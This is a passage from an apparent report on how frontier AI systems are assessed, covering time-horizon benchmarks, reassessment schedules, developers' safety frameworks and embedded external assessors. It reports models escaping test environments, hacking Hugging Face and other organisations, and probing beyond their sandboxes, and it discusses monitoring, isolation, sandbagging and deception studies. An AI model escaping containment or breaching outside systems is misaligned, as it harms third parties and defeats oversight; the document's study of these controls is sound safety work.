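A more serious difficulty is that the two kinds of horizon don't measure quite the same thing:

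| | METR's tests | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained, with a result that a program can mark | Whatever researchers asked for |
| Human time | Measured or estimated for skilled people new to the task | An estimate of the time a human would need |
| Human help | None | Researchers can step in, and often do |
| Success | The result passes the test | An AI classifier judges that the task succeeded |

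The human times could explain much of the gap, because experts may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates are for such experts, the true gap could be as small as 3.3 times at OpenAI, and 4.1 times at Google if the same applies there. If the estimates are for an ordinary skilled programmer, no correction is needed. OpenAI's September description refers only to "a human".

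Impossible requests have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If 15% of what researchers ask for can't be done, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, moving from 80% to 94% shortens the horizon from 27 minutes to less than three. Naam lengthened OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools, and reports that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. But because the curve is so flat, a small error in the allowance changes the result a lot.

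Human help is hard to adjust for. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report involved at least one intervention. A researcher who sees an agent going wrong after ten minutes will naturally correct it, so nobody learns whether it would have recovered alone, whereas METR's testers let the agent carry on. OpenAI's unaided success rates may therefore understate what the agents can do alone, and they certainly understate what a researcher and an agent can do together.

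The gap also depends on the success rate. A curve of METR's type, drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 18 months |

The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie well outside the two-to-eight-hour range of the data. Still, the October figure agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, and the slow growth is consistent with his finding that the 80% horizon has fallen behind the benchmark trend. The 50% horizon has grown much faster, though not as fast as the 3.6-month doubling reported for METR's new tasks. If the best models' 50% horizon on those tasks is about a working week, it is about 18 times as long as OpenAI's. A tenfold difference in human completion times would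 reduce that gap to less than twofold.

Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon doesn't measure how long a job an agent can do reliably in a real company. His larger claim, that the charts are misleading about how fast AI is improving, is better supported for work that must be reliable than for work where a 50% chance of success is enough.

I have found no reply that re-analyses his figures.

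The writer Hanania uses Naam's chart against a critic who had argued from the METR, Epoch AI and RE-Bench trends that timelines are very short. The strongest evidence on the critic's side is METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an interval of 1.3 to 3 times for this speedup. Naam responds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

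Both findings could be true. In October, OpenAI's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per calendar day, and two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times. People who work this way can discard many failures and still get more done. An 80% horizon measures how far researchers can trust one agent with one task, which is only loosely related to how fast the whole laboratory progresses.

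### When the sources disagree

Each kind of evidence has its own typical errors, and it helps to know which way they usually push the result.

| Evidence | Typical errors | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Tasks are cleaner than real work | Overstates usefulness in ordinary jobs |
| Randomised trials | Too few people or successes, and older models | Misses real effects, especially of newer models |
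| Workplace records | Keen people adopt first, and output counts stand in for value | Often overstates the benefit |
| Developers' task records | A changing mix of tasks, uncertain grading, and a company reporting on itself | Can go either way |
| Surveys of users | People misjudge how much the AI helped | Often overstates the benefit |

When sources seem to disagree, an assessor should first check whether they measure the same thing. A benchmark result for a 2026 model and a trial of 2025 models can both be correct. A large rise in coding and a small rise in releases can also both be correct. Averaging such figures is a mistake because the average doesn't describe any model, group of users or outcome.

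If the sources still disagree, it would help to run the same tasks under both sets of conditions. OpenAI could take 100 requests from its records, turn each into a self-contained task with a way to check the result, and time its own experts and skilled outsiders on the tasks. Agents would then attempt them without interruption. If the agents did about as well as METR's curve predicts, missing context and differences in measurement would explain most of Naam's gap. If they still failed, the real tasks would be harder for AI than METR's tasks of the same length.

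When there is no time for that, the consequences of being wrong should decide which result gets more weight. A government worried about misuse should take a high benchmark score seriously even if ordinary users get little from the model, because an attacker can choose the tasks that suit AI, help it when it gets stuck and ignore the failed attempts. But a hospital that wants to leave a system unattended should rely on the lower figure until its own records, including failures, justify a higher one.

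## Deciding when to assess again

An assessor can repeat a test on a fixed schedule, say every six months, or after events such as the arrival of a new model. A fixed schedule is easy to plan for, and the test happens even if nobody has noticed a change. But a model that arrives in February, just after a January test, could go untested until July. Testing after events is quicker, but it fails when nobody notices the event or someone decides it doesn't count.

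### How far ability moves between tests

If the time horizon of a developer's best system doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(T/d)

Suppose a developer has decided that it will need stronger safeguards once its best system has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week. Today's result has to be low enough that the system will still be under 40 hours at the next test:

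highest acceptable result = threshold / 2^(T/d)

The table uses two doubling times from METR's series, the recent 3.6 months and the older seven.

| Time to next test | Growth if d = 3.6 months | Highest acceptable result | Growth if d = 7 months | Highest acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 22 hours | 1.3 times | 30 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 13 hours | 1.8 times | 22 hours |
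| 12 months | 10 times | 4 hours | 3.3 times | 12 hours |

At the faster rate, a developer that tests once a year has to act when the horizon passes four hours, a tenth of the level it is worried about. If it tests every three months, it can wait until the horizon passes 22 hours.

T should also include the time it takes to run the test and respond to the result. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, estimates that testing a model near a dangerous threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings need following up. If a developer tests every three months, needs two weeks to run the test and then takes two months to build safeguards, T is 5.5 months, and the highest acceptable result falls from 22 hours to about 14.

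Measurement error reduces the margin further. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would be just low enough to pass if tests were six months apart and capabilities grew at the faster rate. But the estimate's uncertainty interval extended well beyond 40 hours, so the test could not show that the model was under the threshold even on the day it was tested.

The same calculation gives a warning level for a test that reports a success rate. On a curve as flat as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, a model with a horizon of 12.6 hours would complete about 34% of 40-hour tasks. Waiting for 50% would leave no margin, so a developer that tests on these tasks every six months should act at about 34%, and one that tests every year should act at about 20%.

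It is often more useful to start from the latest result and work out the date of the next test:

T = d × log₂(threshold / latest result)

If the doubling time is 3.6 months and the threshold is 40 hours, a system with a result of 10 hours would reach the threshold in 7.2 months. A system at 20 hours would reach it in 3.6 months, and one at 30 hours in about six weeks. A fixed interval between assessments is therefore too short when a system is far from the threshold and too long when it is close.

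These growth rates describe the best system available at each date. A single model with fixed weights gains capability more slowly, because only its harness, its tools and its users' skill can improve. A hospital that stays with one version can test less often than a developer. If the supplier keeps replacing the model, the hospital's system will improve at closer to the full rate.

The calculation also assumes steady growth, but abilities can jump when a developer releases a new model. A tenfold rise over a year could come entirely from one model released in the second month. A developer that tests every six months with a margin of 3.2 times could then be over its threshold for four months without knowing. Abilities also grow at different speeds, so a doubling time measured on programming tasks is only a guess for biology.

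*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A margin helps with small unexpected jumps in capability, but one wide enough for the largest plausible jump would keep a developer on permanent alert. It makes more sense to combine a moderate margin with tests triggered by events.

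### Events that call for a new test

A new training run is the obvious reason to assess again, but large developers have too many runs to assess each one fully. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers exempt models below a set level of computing power, unless they are specialised in something sensitive, such as biological sequences. Others run automated tests during training, which take days, and look for a jump from the usual pattern to decide which models need more thorough tests. An unexpectedly low score can also be a reason to investigate, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming deliberately.

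Five successive improvements of 15% double a system's ability, although none of them looks like a jump. A developer should therefore compare each version with the last one that was fully assessed, not only with the version before it.

A better harness can matter as much as training, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Users can build one without telling the developer, so someone has to track what outsiders achieve. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, includes monitoring new elicitation techniques and reassessing its tests as needed.

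New tools change what a system can do, even if its skill stays the same. An agent that misreads an invoice does little harm if it only writes a summary, but it can lose money if it has access to a bank account.

Wider access means more users, more unusual requests and more attempts at misuse. The change is greatest when a developer publishes a model's weights or lets customers train the model further, because either step may let users remove its safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* lists both among the changes that can mean an earlier report no longer applies.

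Internal use is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's staff can give models access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. An unreleased model may therefore have access to more than a public one, and it may also be more capable.

An incident is evidence that the earlier assessment missed something, and the same fault may exist elsewhere. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into outside systems during a test, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had done so too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Developers shouldn't wait for confirmed harm before assessing again. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the July incident that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

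A workable rule is to run the quick tests after every such event and a full assessment if they show a jump. If they don't, the full assessment still takes place on the date the formula gives.

### What the written rules require

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds come closest to the arithmetic above. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, an alert threshold is a test result, like the 34% mark in the earlier example, indicating that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The first version, from 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 version refers only to regular testing, without giving an interval, so an outsider can't work out whether an alert threshold is low enough.

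OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only staff use them, major changes in access, and small updates with unexpectedly large gains. It has no fixed interval between assessments. The available version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

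Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and elicitation. Version 3 relies instead on Risk Reports, which explain how the models' capabilities, the possible threats and the company's safeguards fit together. Anthropic promised to publish these every three to six months. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the new version also drops the promise to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

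The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the Code. OpenAI writes a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards, and updates the report if something materially undermines the case for accepting the risks. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether to update the report.

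| Rule | Fixed interval | Events | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Regular tests, with no number | An exceptional gain over earlier models | A response plan at the alert threshold, and a safety review before release at the dangerous level |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | None | New frontier models and agents, major changes in access, unexpected gains | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development at "Critical" |
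| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | A Risk Report every three to six months | A model significantly more capable than those in the last report | An updated account of the risk, with a pause only under certain conditions |
| EU Code of Practice | Six months for Model Reports on the most capable models, 12 months for the developer's framework | Material changes in a model or its use, and serious incidents | A new assessment, and no release if the risk is unacceptable |

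The six-month rule has exceptions. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, but someone has to test the model to find out. It also won't update the report if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That is reasonable when the release goes ahead, because the new model gets its own report. But if OpenAI holds the new model back, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the old report stays in use longer than intended.

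Much also depends on wording, because an outsider can't hold a company to a test that it only "may" run. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, and that the occasions "may include" an updated model. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of language throughout the frameworks of 12 developers, which they scored against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34% (for a version of its policy before version 3), and the median was 18%. They assessed only written promises, and a company may well test more often than it promises.

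At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that companies across the industry should have to prove their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to cross an agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests.

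Perplexity is convenient because a developer can measure it throughout training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. They would not reflect gains from a better harness either, so perplexity could give an early warning but could not replace tests of what the finished system can do.

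### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI's cyber classifications show how quickly a line of models can advance faster than a review schedule anticipates. The *Preparedness Framework* rates a model's cyber capability High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It rates the capability Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal.

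On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High at launch. *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes that treatment as a precaution. Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began giving customers access, with restrictions on the cyber capabilities.

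A yearly review that began in February would next have taken place in February 2027, five months after customers started using Astra. A six-monthly review would have been due on 5 August, the day before OpenAI reached its conclusion, and might have caught the change or just missed it. OpenAI found out when it did because it was testing a new model during development.

The February and August classifications are fairly comparable, since both were precautions. They don't show that cyber ability grew by any particular factor, because nobody has measured the distance between High and Critical. They also concern two different models. GPT-5.3-Codex itself did not become Critical, and a review of it alone might have found little change.

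OpenAI was less prepared for the result than it had expected to be. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the Astra finding, still described the update as forthcoming.

The 2025 text also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, some training and testing of Astra continued under new, stricter security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. OpenAI could argue that the new requirements were the safeguards it had to specify, or that "cannot rule out" fell short of a formal classification, though its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as over a threshold in that situation. An outsider can't tell from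 the published text whether OpenAI kept to its rule. Specifying in advance what would end the halt would have settled the question.

### Why testing has to start before release

Some harms can happen only after a model is publicly released. A novice, for example, can't misuse a model without access to it, so the Frontier Model Forum thinks developers can test for that kind of misuse fairly late. But a model that takes unauthorised actions can do harm while only its developer has it, and thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model.

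In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. A final check before release would have come too late for the unreleased model, because the harm happened during a test.

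Anthropic's disclosure followed on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest misconfigured evaluations to April. Since Anthropic found the evidence only after OpenAI's announcement, at least one breach may have gone unnoticed for about three months.

On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was still training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has also been reviewing its agents' past activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The report doesn't break the incidents down by severity, so it's unclear how many were break-ins.

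A new model may not behave as well as an older one did in the same environment. During internal testing in July, OpenAI found that when a new model built for long tasks reached the limits of its test environment, it often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the environment. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. A developer that had tested the environment only with those earlier models would have learned little about whether the environment could contain the new one.

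In November OpenAI described a procedure that fits these cases better than a single check before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review between stages. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration for now.

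### Precautions during a test

Testing a system for a dangerous ability gives it a reason to use that ability. Testers therefore need some idea of whether they can contain a model before they run their hardest tests on it. They can run the quick tests first, in an environment where the model can't reach anything valuable.

Business Standard reported in November that Anthropic recommends restricted environments and real-time monitoring for cybersecurity tests. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and isolates that training from the underlying computers and other networks. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

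Those attempts were worth making. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their test environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported finding no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors, which does not rule out other routes.

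Monitoring has to cover the tests as well. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal use and frontier training runs, and did not include every run in which a model could use tools. The company has since required monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluations of models at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, though the figure varies a lot.

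The speed of the response depends mostly on how quickly people act. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something suspicious. In the most serious cases, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they should pause the work. By November, OpenAI had a control that could stop further output within 35 seconds of an order. If the August targets still apply, nearly all of the possible delay comes before anyone gives the order. For the most dangerous tests, it would be safer to pause the work automatically and let staff restart it if the alarm proves false.

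Isolation can also lower a score, because an agent without internet access can't look up documentation or download a program. Testers can supply copies of what the agent would probably need, but they should report the restriction with the result.

### Pauses

Tests, and incidents during them, led to several decisions in the second half of 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. The Astra finding on 7 August led to further monitoring, which covered every use of Astra with tools.

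On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI cited both the attack and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, so nobody outside the company can say whether it would have slowed down for the test result alone.

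The September incident led to a second pause, this time of training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. It lasted 11 days, until 1 October, by which time the company had tested its defences and repaired the weaknesses it found. OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, but this is poor evidence that assessments change decisions, because the company said it had decided on the delay independently of any security incidents.

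These pauses were short compared with the pace of progress. Assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months, if a two-week pause delayed a developer's whole programme by two weeks, its best system's horizon on any later date would be less than 10% shorter than without the pause. A six-week delay would make it about 23% shorter. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers can do other work in the meantime. Such pauses are long enough to repair a test environment, but they do little to reduce how often systems need testing.

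## Choosing who assesses and what they may see

Nearly everything outsiders know about these pauses comes from the two companies that made them. A developer knows its own models best, but it also wants to sell them. Whoever organises an assessment therefore has to decide how much of it to leave to the developer, which outsiders to bring in, and what they need to see.

### Four kinds of assessor

| | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
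|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows its own models best, but may not question its own assumptions | Everything | Lowest, because it sells the product | Publishes what it chooses |
| A paid outside firm | Specialist skills, often from work for several clients | What the contract allows | Relies on the client for fees | Usually needs the client's consent |
| An independent non-profit | Specialist skills and its own research methods | What the developer allows | Takes no fee, but needs the developer to invite it back | Writes its own report, often after the developer has removed secrets |
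| A government body | Can draw on secret intelligence about threats | Voluntary, unless a law compels it | Has no sales to protect, though ministers may want the industry to grow | Decides for itself, within secrecy rules |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outside testers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that outside specialists may also think of attacks that the developer's own staff would not.

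Good evidence on what payment does to outside assessors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 in which some plants instead had a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, whose readings other people sometimes checked. The ordinary auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully, and their plants then polluted less. (The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the checking together, so it can't show which of them mattered most.)

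A non-profit can decline payment for its assessments. METR is funded by donations and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It does accept access and free model use from the companies it assesses, and it could not do most of this work without them.

Government bodies have no such customers, but they can still depend on a developer's goodwill. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes one case. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that, in its own tests, the final version blocked every verified serious attempt to get hacking help. The UK's AISI could not properly test that version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. For a government body, the right to test the version customers will get may matter more than another dozen specialists.

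### What each level of access can answer

More access is worth having only if assessors need it to answer their question. An ordinary account is enough to find out whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but not whether a developer's staff follow its safety rules.

| What the assessor can see | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|
| The public product | What can an ordinary user get the model to do, and do the safeguards hold? |
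| The finished model with safeguards off and its private reasoning visible | What dangerous work can the model do, and does it recognise the test? |
| Unreleased models and earlier versions | How far is the developer ahead of its public products, and when did an ability first appear? |
| Training data, code, computing records and logs of internal use | Had the model seen the test answers, what is driving progress, and do the monitors cover every use? |
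| Staff and their internal messages | Do people follow the written rules, and what has the assessor not thought to ask about? |

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage is too late to catch harm inside the company, and that the risk depends on the company's controls as well as the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells AI monitoring software and wants to be an embedded assessor, but the July break-out from OpenAI's test environment supports the argument.

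An embedded assessor works inside the developer. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this allows deeper access under tighter security, which makes sense because the assessor can read sensitive material without taking it away. GovAI recommends starting with how a developer monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

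For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, the developers approved what it could disclose, and METR then published a joint report. It assessed companies instead of individual models and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so assessments don't have to wait for a model release.

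### METR inside Anthropic

In its next large study, METR examined a single company, Anthropic, in more depth. It tried to measure how much AI was accelerating AI research there. If models greatly speed up work on their successors, dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning, and outsiders who see only the public products would find out late.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, AI use and Anthropic's forecasts for future models. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free tokens (units of model use), which they used mostly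 to analyse the data. METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Staff on the project disagreed, but most held this view and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

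The main measurement behind this conclusion is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. METR estimated that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, with training runs that ended between July and October. An assessor with access only to public models would have missed the latest part of the trend.

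The choice of analysis mattered even more. Other reasonable ways of handling the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR also lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic as a reason why it might be overestimating the acceleration. Suppose a typical developer had been gaining 14 points a year while Anthropic gained only 10. If Anthropic now gains 19, it is moving 1.9 times as fast as it used to, but only about 1.4 times as fast as the typical developer did. Part of the speed-up would then be Anthropic catching up. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

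### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The computing power that researchers use for experiments may still have contributed, and Tadepalli suspects it caused a good part of the acceleration. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

Its rough guess is that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is easy to mistake for 80% of the progress. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, so without AI, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, or about 1.15 times if the causes multiply instead of adding up. Either way, AI help would be making the company roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

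Employees gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

METR's interviews suggested that AI was assisting people rather than doing research alone, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that was likely to stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its latest view. An assessor who had left halfway through might have published a different answer, which is a good reason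 to distrust short visits.

Like other results on checkable tasks, the speed-up may not carry over to ordinary work, though METR also found signs that the index sometimes understates real effects.

### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could state its main conclusions and disclose whether any redactions mattered to those conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

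Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this criticism. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

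The second reason is serious because publishing a method for accelerating AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. But removing such material also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of it was dangerous and how much was only valuable to competitors. A second assessor with no stake in Anthropic could read the full version and state publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions. That would reveal no more secrets to competitors, and readers would no longer depend on a single team's judgment.

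### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the speed-up from AI is below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in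 the private version.

The figure of 1.97 is technically less than 2, but a reader of the public version would have imagined a wider gap. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Only someone with access to both versions could have discovered the understatement.

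Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November. In a comment that Zvi quotes, she wrote that from her reading of the new study and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She had three more months of evidence than Anthropic did when it wrote the August report, so both could have been right at the time.

A measurement this noisy can't show whether a company is above or below a threshold of 2. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a range of probabilities around 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2, before accounting for doubts about the index itself. Anthropic would be under the threshold if the policy requires proof of a crossing, but over it if the policy requires action whenever the company can't rule one out. A policy has to specify in advance which rule applies and who makes the decision,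 or the developer will choose after seeing the number.

METR's reviews have at least given Anthropic specific criticisms to answer. In May, METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do all of it. In November, McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis of its pace and its position under the policy.

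### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to host embedded evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI said they would receive some of the resources its researchers have, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each would study, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) sets out many of the restrictions.

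| Assessor | What it will study | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed" access, for a narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Four months, with selected models, some of them unreleased. OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview and may withhold information |
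| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and models that gain high scores by cheating | Six weeks, with a handful of models. OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Transluce has been the most open about its terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see raw reasoning, at least one internal model, many records of past training and test runs, and documents about safety cases. OpenAI pays for the computing power but does not pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI must approve each assessor and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will publish what further access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

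It also says that this is not comparable to employee-level access, which more or less settles whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about how a manager handled a safety problem might reasonably keep quiet.

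OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and OpenAI has a process for giving them statements about what they have learned informally. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that has broader access, but they haven't settled the details.

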